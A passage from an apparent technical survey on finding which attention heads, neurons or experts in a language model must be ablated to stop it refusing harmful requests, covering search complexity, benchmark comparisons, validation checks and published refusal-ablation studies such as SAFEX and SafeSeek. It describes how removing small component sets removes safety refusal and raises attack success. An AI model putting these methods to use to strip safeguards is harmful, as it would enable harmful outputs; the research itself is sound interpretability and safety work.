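NP-complete problems are NP-hard, but a proposed answer to one is easy to check. A proposed global sufficient circuit is hard to check, because the check must cover every input, and the problem belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, a class that is probably harder still. The coNP problems require proof that something never happens.

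A "necessary set" in this report corresponds to the second row. Adolfi and colleagues reserve "necessary circuit" for the stronger requirement in the fourth row. If ablating head A stops a model refusing but ablating heads A and C together restores refusal, {A} belongs in the second row but not the fourth, because a circuit without A and C still works.

Checking every set of k components out of n takes about nᵏ tests. An algorithm in which k affected only a constant factor, and not the exponent of n, would scale better as n grows. Adolfi and colleagues prove that such an algorithm is unlikely to exist for finding either sufficient circuits or ablation sets, even in shallow networks with few inputs and outputs. They also rule out efficient algorithms that always find a set within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

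The search is easy if the circuit doesn't have to be small. A sufficient circuit is *quasi-minimal* if the investigator knows at least one member whose removal breaks it. To find one, the investigator puts the components in any order and bisects the list. The full list works and the empty list doesn't, so at some point between them adding one component makes the circuit work. Hadad and colleagues compare the number of tests this takes with the number needed for stronger guarantees. For 1,024 heads, bisection takes 10 tests, one greedy pass takes 1,024, and repeated passes until no single head can be removed can take about half a million. Bisection may, however, return a circuit with hundreds of heads that do nothing. Unlike Oskin's bisection for the smallest k, this one doesn't need monotonicity, because any point where adding a component makes the circuit work will do.

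Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why its circuits often look reasonable without being minimal or faithful on new inputs. They also report an encouraging result about robustness within a small set. A found set of eight heads has only 256 subsets, so an investigator can test them all to learn which combinations matter.

An even simpler worst case for a search that uses only scores is a model that stops refusing only when one particular set of ten heads is ablated, and refuses at the normal rate under every other mask. The scores of the other masks don't help locate that set, so the search can only find it by chance among 3.3 × 10²³ candidates.

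These worst-case results show that every efficient algorithm fails on some networks, but those networks may look nothing like trained ones, so the results don't imply that typical cases are hard. In Llama-2-7b-chat, Zhou and colleagues got most of their effect from a single head. The proofs also concern exact agreement between outputs, whereas a search for refusal components only needs a set that brings an average below a threshold. Adolfi and colleagues agree that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easy, but they think the evidence so far is against it. Their evidence is the mixed record of existing methods, which is weak because a poor method can fail on an easy problem.

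*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example of how a model's structure can make a hard check feasible, though it concerns the model's inputs rather than its components. Proving that a system can do without one input is coNP-complete in general. Simas studied a digit classifier that reads 16 image blocks with four possible values each, which allows about 4.3 billion inputs. The classifier was a decision tree, so comparing its leaves was enough to check every possible input. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce its answers on 510 test images, but 15 were necessary across all possible inputs. A set of components that looks sufficient on a few hundred prompts may similarly fail on others, and there is no comparable shortcut for checking language models.

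### Gradient methods on the MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, provides the best evidence on how exact ablation compares with gradient methods. Its circuit track covers four language models and four kinds of task: name completion, arithmetic, simple multiple choice and school science questions. Each method ranks a model's edges or components. The benchmark then keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on, up to 100%, replaces everything else with values from an altered prompt, and plots faithfulness against circuit size.

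The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best. CMD suits a search for a set that reproduces the model, while CPR is higher for any set that makes the right answer more likely. The table shows CMD for rankings of edges.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
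| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Mask trained by gradients | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Integrated gradients make the linear estimate more accurate by averaging the gradient over several points, here five, between the altered and the original input. Exact patching measures the true effect of each edge, yet it scores best only on GPT-2 and does little better than chance on multiple choice. In a small model trained to contain a known circuit, it ranked the circuit's edges below the others more often than not.

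Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between exact patching and attribution patching. The first is that exact patching took so long that they ran it on fewer examples. This is plausible, because an exact effect averaged over a few prompts can be a worse estimate than an approximate one averaged over many. For example, if an edge's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, exact measurement on 50 prompts has a standard error of 0.042, while an approximation that is off by 0.02 on average but uses 1,000 prompts has a typical error of 0.022. The second explanation is that exact patching measures each edge alone. Attribution patching does too, so this can't account for the gap.

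Later entries improved on the gradient methods mostly by combining them or by dealing with noise. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) covers eight methods from three teams. One team's method, which slightly lowered CMD on several tasks, included recalculating edge scores on resampled training data and discarding edges whose sign kept changing. Another team, in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), used quick gradient scores as the starting point for a slower method, a trained mask. This raised CPR on GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.37, slightly above the 2.30 of exact patching, but made no difference on Qwen-2.5's multiple-choice task.

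The method in *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) has the highest score so far, an average CPR of 5.6 on the benchmark's hidden test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It trains one ranking of components for all circuit sizes. Each training step draws a new size, keeps roughly that many of the top-ranked components, and uses the gradient to adjust the ranking. In the paper's own comparison, the method was significantly better than every baseline, including exact patching, on a paired test with the Holm–Bonferroni correction.

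A circuit that reproduced the model perfectly at every size would have a CPR of about 1, however, so a CPR of 5.6 means that these circuits favour the right answer several times as strongly as the model does. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise the measure for rewarding this, and for giving most of its weight to large circuits. A random ranking scores about 0.25 just from the last step, where the circuit grows from half the model to all of it. They therefore add a measure that counts how often the circuit still favours the right answer and gives small circuits more weight.

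A method can also avoid both ablations and gradients. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) record activations during ordinary forward passes and use a sparse regression to predict each component's activity from that of earlier components. On small models with known circuits, their method was as accurate as attribution patching with integrated gradients and took less time. But the regression finds components that vary together, and a head can respond to harmful content without refusal depending on it. The method could supply a shortlist where backpropagation doesn't fit in memory, but every head on it would still need an ablation.

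MIB and the shared task favour gradient-based methods because their main measure, the difference between two next-token scores, has an exact derivative, unlike a judge's verdict. Neither benchmark tests refusal or includes group testing, Shapley sampling or evolutionary search, so we can't use them to tell which gradient-free method is best.

### Choosing a method

Without a direct comparison, the choice of method has to be based on the compute requirements above and the known ways each method fails. The suggestions below assume about 100 prompts per mask.

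| Components | Backups expected | Score and budget | Reasonable choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 12, such as a shortlist | Any number | Judged replies, up to 4,096 masks | Score every mask |
| About 1,000 | Few | Judged replies, a few hundred masks | Group testing |
| About 1,000 | Few | First-token score, about 2,000 masks | Sweep, then forward selection from the best 100 |
| About 1,000 | Pairs | Either score, about 1,000 masks | Group testing with all pairs of groups |
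| About 1,000 | Unknown | First-token score, 5,000 to 10,000 masks | Regression, then interactions on a shortlist of 30 |
| About 1,000 | Several groups that interact | First-token score, tens of thousands of masks | Evolutionary search or learned probabilities, starting from a regression |
| Tens of thousands or more | Few | A differentiable stand-in is available | Gradient prefilter, then exact ablations |
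| Tens of thousands or more | Few | No room for backpropagation | Group testing, starting with whole layers or blocks |

An investigator who doesn't know how much redundancy to expect can get a first indication from the joint ablation of a sweep's top heads, described earlier. If the result suggests there are backups, a larger sweep would waste money.

A gradient prefilter is worth considering even for 1,000 heads, because it takes little computation. Attribution patching on 100 prompts takes 200 forward and 100 backward passes. The investigator keeps the 128 top-ranked heads, a generous number because the estimates can rank important heads too low, and runs forward selection on those with exact ablations. Choosing ten heads takes 1,235 masks, or 123,500 forward passes with a first-token score. Judging five candidate sets on 400 new prompts each adds 100,000 generated tokens. The whole search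 takes about 224,000 passes, compared with 51 million for forward selection from all heads with judged replies.

This prefilter will miss backup heads. Running it again with the found set ablated can recover some of them, and takes another 300 passes. If the heads that matter act only after the opening of a reply, the search has to go back to using judged replies and cover all the heads.

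## Checking that a found set is real

A search always returns a set of components, even when the good score comes from luck, general damage to the model or an arbitrary choice between equivalent heads. Five checks help rule these out: new prompts, random controls, tests of necessity and sufficiency, a test of each member, and a repeat of the whole search. The example for all five is an invented search over 1,024 heads that returned six: A, B, C, D, F and H. Ablating all six lowers the refusal rate on the search prompts from 0.94 to 0.08.

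### New prompts

The investigator first scores the set on prompts that the search never used. If the refusal rate on 400 new prompts is 0.11, three points above the rate found in the search, the gap is the ordinary bias from picking the lowest of many scores, and 0.11 is the figure to report. If the rate is 0.55, the set mostly fits peculiarities of the search prompts.

If refusal returns only for subjects or wordings that were missing from the search prompts, the set may still be real but narrower than its description. It is therefore worth breaking the score down by subject and wording before discarding the set. New prompts from the same source may have the same gaps, so some should come from a different collection, with different phrasing.

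### Matched random controls

Ablating any six heads does some damage, so the investigator needs to compare the found set with random sets. A matched random control has the same size, component type and layer distribution as the found set. If the found set has three heads in one layer, two in another and one in a third, each control takes three, two and one of the other heads in those layers. The draws should exclude the found heads because otherwise, in a model with 32 heads per layer, 37% of the controls would contain at least one of them.

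A found set needs to be compared with more than one control. If x of M controls lower refusal at least as much as the found set on the same new prompts, the p-value is (x + 1)/(M + 1). The lowest possible p-value is therefore 0.5 with one control and about 0.005 with 200. *SafeEvo* is one refusal study that includes a random control.

The spread of the controls' scores is informative too:

- If most controls also bring refusal close to 0.11, the behaviour is sensitive to any damage in those layers, and the six heads are not special.
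- If controls from the whole model do nothing but layer-matched ones do a lot, the search has found important layers rather than important heads.
- If most controls do nothing but a few work as well as the found set, there are probably other sets like it.

The controls also need a score on harmless questions. If ablating the found set lowers accuracy there by ten points and ablating the controls lowers it by one, part of the found set's effect on refusal may be general damage.

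A random control can be too easy to beat. Makou and colleagues compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. But they drew the random edges from the whole network without requiring them to connect, so many of those sets probably had no complete path from input to output. For heads, the top six from a plain sweep are a harder comparison. If they do as well as the set from a longer search, the extra computation didn't produce a better set.

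### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablating the set tests whether it is necessary, and ablating everything else tests whether it is sufficient. If the search covered only attention heads, the sufficiency test ablates the other 1,018 heads and leaves the MLP layers intact. The set passes this test only if the model still refuses harmful prompts and still answers harmless ones, because a badly damaged model may give the same refusal to everything.

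| Refusal disappears without the set | Refusal survives with only the set | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | The set carries the behaviour, and nothing outside it can take over |
| Yes | No | The behaviour passes through the set but also needs other components |
| No | Yes | The set can do the job, but so can components outside it |
| No | No | The set contributes at most part of the behaviour |

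The second row is the normal result for a small necessary set, and is a failure only if the investigator has claimed that the set explains refusal. The third row is a failure if the search was for a necessary set, and the next step is to search again with the set ablated.

Passing both tests doesn't show that a set is the only one that would pass. In the four larger models that Makou and colleagues studied, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy when run alone. Across all five models, removing a circuit's edges reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the rest. Yet circuits for the same task often shared fewer than half of their edges. Different circuits can all pass the removal test if they share an essential part.

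### Testing each member

A set can pass every test so far and still contain heads that do nothing, particularly if the investigator fixed its size in advance. The investigator can check a necessary set for such heads by restoring one head at a time while keeping the others ablated.

| Head restored | Refusal rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.11 |
| A | 0.52 |
| B | 0.38 |
| C | 0.60 |
| D | 0.41 |
| F | 0.11 |
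| H | 0.12 |

Restoring F or H alone doesn't change the refusal rate, so neither has been shown to be necessary. The investigator should drop F from the set, repeat the test on the remaining five components, and only then decide about H. If ablating either F or H were enough to block refusal, each would look unnecessary while the other was ablated, but restoring both would bring refusal back. Here the refusal rate stays at 0.12 with both restored, so the set shrinks to A, B, C and D.

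Failing this test undermines claims about the individual heads, such as that refusal involves six heads in three layers, but not the claim that refusal depends on the set. With 400 prompts the standard error is about 0.016, so the test can't detect a member whose restoration adds only one or two percentage points.

Testing the members of a found set cannot reveal a smaller set elsewhere in the model. In the exclusive-or network that Hadad and colleagues use as an example, one component outputs x₁ and another outputs x₁ ⊕ x₂, where ⊕ is exclusive-or. Together they give the correct answer, x₂, and the pair fails if either is removed. But a third component outputs x₂ by itself. An investigator who started with the pair would find that it passed the test, and would have to search again to find the third component.

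### Repeating the whole search

The last check repeats the whole search, including the choice of threshold and set size, on resampled prompts. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws as many prompts as the original sample had, with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. The investigator then averages the Jaccard index over all pairs of the resulting sets. The table shows five repeats of the invented search, before any testing of members, all scored on the same 400 new prompts.

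| Run | Heads found | Refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B, C, D, F, H | 0.11 |
| 2 | A, B, C, E, G, J | 0.12 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, K, L | 0.10 |
| 4 | A, B, C, E, F, M | 0.12 |
| 5 | A, B, C, D, G, N | 0.11 |

The scores are equal within sampling error, but no two sets are the same. Six of the ten pairs share four of their eight distinct heads (Jaccard index 0.50), and the other four share three of nine (0.33), giving a mean index of 0.43. An investigator who stopped after run 1 would have reported D, F and H as confidently as A, B and C.

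A few more masks explain the disagreement:

| Ablated | Refusal rate |
| --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0.42 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.12 |
| A, B, C, E | 0.12 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.11 |
| F, G, H, J, K, L, M, N | 0.92 |

The eight heads in the last row are noise. The search had to return six heads when four were enough, so it filled the other two places by chance. But D and E are real alternatives, since ablating either one along with A, B and C is enough, and ablating both adds nothing. Testing the members of each set leaves {A, B, C, D} three times and {A, B, C, E} twice, and the mean index rises to 0.76. More prompts would not bring it to 1, because the two sets work equally well.

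If repeated searches find different sets with widely varying scores, the search is unreliable and needs more prompts or more masks. If all the sets agree, the result is stable but may still be wrong, because a sweep that misses backup heads will miss them on every repeat.

A Jaccard index also needs a baseline. Two random sets of k components out of n have an index of about k/(2n − k), which is 0.003 for six heads out of 1,024 but 0.10 for six out of the 32 heads in a single layer. Almost any search will beat 0.003. Even two sets of six that share five heads have an index of only 0.71.

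An investigator who has stored the result for each head on each prompt can repeat a sweep without running the model again, because resampling only changes which results are averaged. The same is true of regression on a fixed collection of random masks. Forward selection and group testing choose later masks based on earlier results, so each repeat needs new runs. Five repeats of forward selection from the best 100 heads take about 9,400 masks.

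### How stable published searches are

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats circuit discovery as estimation from a sample. A component's effect varies from prompt to prompt, so its importance is its average effect over all prompts of the relevant kind, which a search estimates from only some of them. The search then applies a cut-off to these estimates, so small errors can change which circuit it finds.

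When the value on one edge of GPT-2 small was replaced at a time, the standard deviation of the edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The figure for exact effects applies directly to forward-only search, but averaging reduces the variation. At that ratio, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the effect. Strong components will keep their high ranks, while those near the cut-off will change rank from one sample of prompts to the next.

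They then ran whole searches on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using attribution patching with integrated gradients. The tasks were name completion, the later-year task and subject–verb agreement, in which the model chooses a singular or plural verb. The circuit error in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| What changed between searches | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
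| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts resampled with replacement, 100 times | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New data sets of the same general kind | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Oddly, resampling did more damage than new data or new wording. This may be partly because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original prompts, so each search has less varied data to work with. The rows also cover different tasks. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, so the paraphrasing row leaves out a task whose circuits had errors of around 0.75 in one of the Llama models. The table is good evidence that resampling alone can change a circuit a great deal, but weak evidence that paraphrasing matters less.

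Changing the settings also had large effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, six of seven configurations had almost the same error on the later-year task, 0.19 or 0.20, but their circuits had between 10 and 28 edges. One 10-edge circuit shared only three edges with the 28-edge reference circuit, which gave an index of 0.09. The difference in size accounts for part of this, since the index would have been only 0.36 even if the reference circuit had contained all ten edges.

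Méloux and colleagues also built corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the model's input and found that the circuit changed with the strength of the noise. The corresponding choice in an ablation search is the replacement value, so the search is worth repeating with a different one.

One tentatively suggested minimum for calling a circuit stable is a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. This is too strict for small sets of heads, because replacing one head in a set of fewer than ten lowers the index to 0.80 or below. For small sets, reporting how often each head appears across the resamples is more useful.

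They expect the instability to affect other methods, because any search must average over a limited set of prompts and then decide what to keep. This argument should apply to forward-only search, though their exact figures may not, because choosing among 1,024 heads produces fewer near-ties than choosing among tens of thousands of edges.

### Different templates, different circuits

A search run on prompts with mixed wordings assumes that the model handles them all the same way. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tested this by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written in several templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost nothing between groups. Circuits also differed between templates on the other tasks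 and in a second model.

This may not conflict with the index of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, because Méloux and colleagues averaged over many prompts before choosing a circuit. They also left out paraphrases for subject–verb agreement, the task Wu and colleagues use to illustrate the split.

Wu and colleagues used gradients, but their finding that circuits cluster by template probably also applies to forward-only search. Makou and colleagues cite a study by Franco and colleagues that traced circuits with a single forward pass per prompt and found the same clustering. For refusal, this suggests running the search separately on direct questions, role-play requests and other forms, then testing each set on the prompts of the others. Wu and colleagues also argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can list every template. A refusal set that holds up on every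 form of request tested may therefore fail on an untested one.

For variation due to resampling, they propose a better estimator. Integrated gradients multiply the total change in an activation a by the average gradient. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, goes from the corrupted input to the original one in steps and multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in a at that step:

CEAP score = Σ gₖ(aₖ₊₁ − aₖ),

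where gₖ is the gradient at step k. Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 2, and by 0.1 in the second, where it is 0. Integrated gradients give 1.0 × 1 = 1.0, while CEAP gives 1.8, because nearly all of the change happened where it affected the output.

The CEAP paper proves that if a model's output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches by their true effects, which integrated gradients may fail to do. It also tests stability by comparing the circuits found with four sets of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000. In four models, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as those from integrated gradients. A forward-only search doesn't need this improvement, because an exact replacement already measures each branch's true effect in the case the proof covers, so CEAP is relevant only to a gradient prefilter.

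### Voting over resampled prompts

If repeated searches disagree, one option is to keep only the components on which nearly all of them agree. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this into a procedure with a guarantee:

1. Delete each prompt from the data set at random with probability p.
2. Run the search on the prompts that remain.
3. Repeat both steps, usually 1,000 times, and count how often each component is in the result.
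4. Accept a component if its share of the votes is reliably above a threshold τ, reject it if the share against it is, and otherwise leave it undecided.

The random masks here delete prompts and not components. An edit means adding, removing or replacing one prompt. According to the guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, the decision on an accepted or rejected component stays the same for any data set within r edits of the original, where

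r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ)/ln p⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down.

A short argument leads to the same formula. If random deletion removes every edited prompt, the search receives the same input from both data sets. This has probability pʳ, so the edits can change a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. A share above τ therefore stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5, though it could still fall below τ on the edited data.

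With the usual settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives r = 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single example. Deleting 90% of the examples each time raises r to 5, but would leave a search with about 20 of its 200 prompts. Anani and colleagues report radii of up to 59 on larger data sets.

The main tests used image classifiers, with a separate circuit for each class. The table compares certified circuits in ResNet-101 with ordinary ones, which keep the highest-scoring channels in each layer. ImageNet-A is a collection of unusually difficult photographs.

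| Test images | Full model's accuracy | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 78% | 83%, with 70% of the channels | 95%, with 34% of the channels |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60%, with 40% of the channels | 94%, with 34% of the channels |

A circuit that scores 94% where the full model scores 7% is not reproducing the model's behaviour. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit biased towards "crocodile" on every image would score well on crocodiles. The reduction in size is better evidence than accuracy that voting removes components of little value. In GPT-2 small, certified circuits matched the perfect accuracy of ordinary ones on three language tasks, with 38% to 75% fewer edges.

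The voting works with any search method and the guarantee does not depend on gradients, although the language tests used integrated gradients and the default scores for images also use gradients. Storing intermediate results kept the total time to about 2.4 times that of a single search. Voting on a sweep with stored results would be just as easy, but repeating forward selection 1,000 times would take nearly two million masks.

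Voting has a serious weakness when there are several good answers. In the example with five runs, suppose further repeats keep choosing D 60% of the time and E 40%. With τ = 0.95, both would remain undecided and the certified set would be {A, B, C}, which is stable but leaves refusal at 0.42, so it no longer removes the behaviour. A simple majority would keep D and give a working set, but it would hide E as an alternative. The investigator therefore has to score any set a vote produces.

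### Noise or several valid sets

Disagreement between searches can mean that the method is noisy, or that several sets are equally valid. Enough prompts and masks would eliminate disagreement caused by noise, but not disagreement caused by several valid sets. Méloux and colleagues say they can't tell from their results which explanation is correct. In GPT-2 small, the Jaccard indices sometimes formed separate clusters, as they would with several distinct circuits, but a few edges near the cut-off could produce the same pattern.

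The most direct evidence for several valid circuits comes from Makou and colleagues, who used ACDC, a search that needs only forward passes. They varied how common the words in the prompts were and ran three searches, each on fresh prompts, for each of five conditions in five Pythia models. Within a condition, the mean index fell from 0.79 in the smallest model to 0.39 in the largest. Yet circuits performed about as well on another search's prompts as on their own, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02.

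Some edges appeared in only one condition. Adding them to the edges common to all five conditions improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% of the gain on their own condition, so they were not specialised for common or rare words. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the fully shared edges lacked. In the largest model, the fully shared edges alone reached only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, so keeping only the edges found by every search can discard most of a working circuit.

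A test that finds no functional difference is convincing only if it can detect a difference that exists. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or look up a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components. When the same search was run on these models, the index was 0.79 between circuits from repeated searches on one rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

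Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes the conclusion that different circuits are interchangeable. The study covers one model, GPT-2 small, and one task, name completion. Mahale varied, in combination, the choices on which two competent analysts might differ, such as the replacement value, the score and the size threshold, and 7,561 combinations produced a circuit. All the search methods used gradients. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. The two most common conclusions were that the behaviour depends mainly on early layers and that it depends mainly on late layers.

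Mahale also measured how often pairs of discovered circuits led to different conclusions about layers and size, and compared this with the rate for random circuits of the same sizes. With size held fixed, the rate was 27% for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones, so the discovered circuits do carry information about the model. With all sizes pooled, the discovered circuits looked less stable than the random ones, at 73% against 68%, because large random circuits touch every component and so always lead to the same conclusion. A comparison with random sets can therefore mislead if it mixes sizes.

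The stronger challenge to Makou and colleagues comes from comparing which prompts Mahale's circuits got right. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015. The two circuits in a pair were right about equally often, but they were right on the same prompts hardly more often than chance would predict. Mahale concludes that they can't be versions of one mechanism.

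That claim is stronger than the data support. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and circuits of that size were right on about half the prompts, so many of them barely did the task. Agreement rose with circuit size to 92%, at which point accuracy was about 95%. This is similar to the 78% to 93% that Makou and colleagues found in their four larger models. Kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the accurate circuits, which shows that their few mistakes fell on different prompts. They may still share a mechanism. In both studies, a good average score did not guarantee that two circuits would behave alike on a particular prompt.

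Makou and colleagues distinguish three possibilities: noise, a choice between equally good subsets, and a model that itself contains several independent routes to the same answer. They consider their results consistent with the third but not proof of it. Ablating several of the circuits, separately and together, would test it more directly.

Finding several valid necessary sets doesn't imply that the model has several ways to produce the behaviour. If D passes its output to E, ablating either one breaks the same chain, so the two sets in the invented example would disable one mechanism at different points. Several *sufficient* sets are better evidence of redundancy, since each can produce the behaviour with the other ablated. In the invented example, the refusal rate is 0.42 with A, B and C ablated, and ablating either D or E as well lowers it to 0.12, even though the other is intact. D and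 E therefore don't behave as backups for each other, at least while A, B and C are ablated. The finding to report is then a core of A, B and C, plus one of D or E.

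## What searches for refusal components have reported

Several studies report that switching off a small part of a model stops it from refusing many harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues found this for single attention heads. *SAFEX* (2025) selects experts in mixture-of-experts models by how often the router uses them. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranks heads by how strongly they write to a direction linked to refusal. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains masks over heads and neurons by gradient descent, and *SafeEvo* does the same for neurons alone. The table gives one main result from each.

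| Study | Switched off | How chosen | Gradients | Random control for the ablation | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues | 1 of 1,024 heads | Search by internal response | No | All heads tried singly | Attack success 4% → 64% |
| Huang and colleagues | Up to 200 heads | Projection on a refusal direction | No | None in the main text | Large rise in harmful replies, shown as a graph |
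| *SAFEX* | 12 of 6,144 experts | Routing frequency | No | None | Refusals 93.6% → 71.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | 3.03% of heads, 0.79% of neurons | Trained mask | Yes | None in the main text | Attack success 0.8% → 96.9% |
| *SafeEvo* | Under 1% of MLP neurons | Trained mask | Yes | One random mask | Refusals 61.0% → 0.6% (random: 22.6%) |

Only Zhou and colleagues searched over combinations of components using forward passes alone. Huang and colleagues and *SAFEX* also avoid gradients, but they rank components by their activity and use ablation only to test the result. The two largest effects come from trained masks, which used gradients but also switched off thousands of neurons, so we can't tell from the table whether the gradients or the size of the ablation made the effects larger.

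### Experts chosen by routing frequency

*SAFEX* ran each model on plain harmful requests, on the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusal), and on harmless requests, and counted how often the router picked each expert. Because these counts depend on the prompts, it drew several samples and kept only the experts that ranked near the top in every one, a procedure called stability selection. Experts that passed for the plain harmful requests but not for the jailbreaks became the candidates for controlling refusal. *SAFEX* then blocked the router from choosing these candidates.

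| Model | Experts masked | Refusals before | Refusals after | Refusals of jailbreaks, nothing masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat | 5 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 52.0% |
| deepseek-moe-16b-chat | 5 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 2 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 47.0% |

The paper reports a 22% decrease for Qwen3, measured in percentage points; the relative decrease is 23.5%. The model still refuses seven in ten harmful requests, so the 12 experts are not a necessary set by any strict threshold.

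The researchers did not mask random experts for comparison, and they report no scores on harmless tasks after masking. They compared their experts with random ones only in a separate experiment, where they trained classifiers to detect harmful prompts from the experts' outputs. Masking may well have damaged the model generally, especially given how they chose the experts. Their selection excluded experts that were also often active on jailbreaks, but not those that were also often active on harmless prompts, and they found that routing on harmless prompts resembled routing on plain harmful ones. Some of the 12 may therefore be experts that the model uses for ordinary text.

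One comparison counts against that explanation. Without stability selection, the same method chose 15 experts in Qwen3, and masking them lowered refusals by only 7 points. Masking a dozen or so busy experts evidently does not always cause a 22-point drop. But this is only one alternative set in one model, and testing a few hundred random sets from the same layers would provide much stronger evidence.

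### Heads ranked by a refusal direction

A refusal direction is the average residual stream on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that subtracting it while a model runs suppresses refusal. Huang and colleagues use it to score heads. If r is the direction and oₕ is the output of head h at the last token of a prompt, the score is

sₕ = |oₕ · r| / ‖r‖.

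Huang and colleagues score every head on a prompt in one forward pass, whereas a sweep would need 1,024 passes. They then mask the n highest-scoring heads for that prompt.

The formula has two weaknesses as a measure of how much refusal depends on a head. It ignores the sign, so a head that contributes 3 towards refusal gets the same score as one that contributes 3 against it, although removing the second could strengthen refusal. It also uses the head's output itself rather than the difference in output between harmful and harmless prompts, so a head that always writes a large constant along r will rank high even if it carries no information about harm.

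Huang and colleagues tested four chat models from the Llama and Qwen families on 50 prompts from AdvBench, with Llama-Guard-3 as the judge. They report that masking a moderate number of heads made harmful replies much more common. Their example of a harmful reply comes from Llama-3 with 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total. At around 200 heads, replies became very short or incoherent. One Qwen model answered that it was not sure what the user meant in 4% of cases with 100 heads masked and 46% with 200. A harmfulness judge would label such a reply safe, and a phrase matcher that searches for "sorry" would count it as a refusal. Huang and colleagues treat it as a sign of confusion rather than recovered safety.

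Some heads were among the top 50 for every prompt. Huang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that safety is concentrated, but the constant part of a head's output could produce the same pattern. The experiment did not mask random heads for comparison, so it shows only that masking 5% or more of a model's heads can stop it refusing, not that refusal depends on those heads in particular.

They also found the high-scoring heads mostly in the middle and later layers, whereas Zhou and colleagues found theirs mainly in early layers. Both results could be correct, because the projection measures only what a head directly writes along the refusal direction, while ablating an early head also changes everything that later components compute from its output.

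### Masks trained with gradients

Yu and colleagues trained their masks on 100 examples so that a small circuit would refuse harmful requests and the rest of the model would comply. They then removed the circuit and measured attack success, here the share of replies that Llama-Guard-3 classified as harmful. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by component type. AgentHarm is a benchmark of harmful tasks not used to train the masks, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

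| Components removed | Attack success, training distribution | Attack success, AgentHarm | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.8% | 7.9% | 69.7% |
| 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 81.5% | 64.2% |
| 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 96.6% | 64.2% |

Removing neurons alone worked about as well as removing both neurons and heads. Removing 91 heads affected safety less and harmed general knowledge more. A search restricted to heads may therefore fail to find a clean necessary set even if one exists among the neurons. The result on AgentHarm makes it unlikely that the mask only fits its training prompts, and the fall of 5.5 points on MMLU is too small to suggest that the model is broken. There is no comparison with a random mask of the same size.

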